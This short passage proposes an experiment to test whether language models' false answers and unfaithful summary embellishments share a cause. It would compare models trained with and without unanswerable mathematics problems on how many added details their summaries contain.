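Researchers could test fairly cleanly whether false answers and unfaithful summaries share a cause by training some models with unanswerable mathematics problems mixed in, as in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, and others without them. Both groups would summarize the same articles, and people would sort the details the models added into benign and serious ones. If the models that had learned to decline unanswerable problems added fewer details, that would support a shared cause. If both groups' summaries were equally faithful, guessing and embellishing would be separate habits,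 at least in models of that size.
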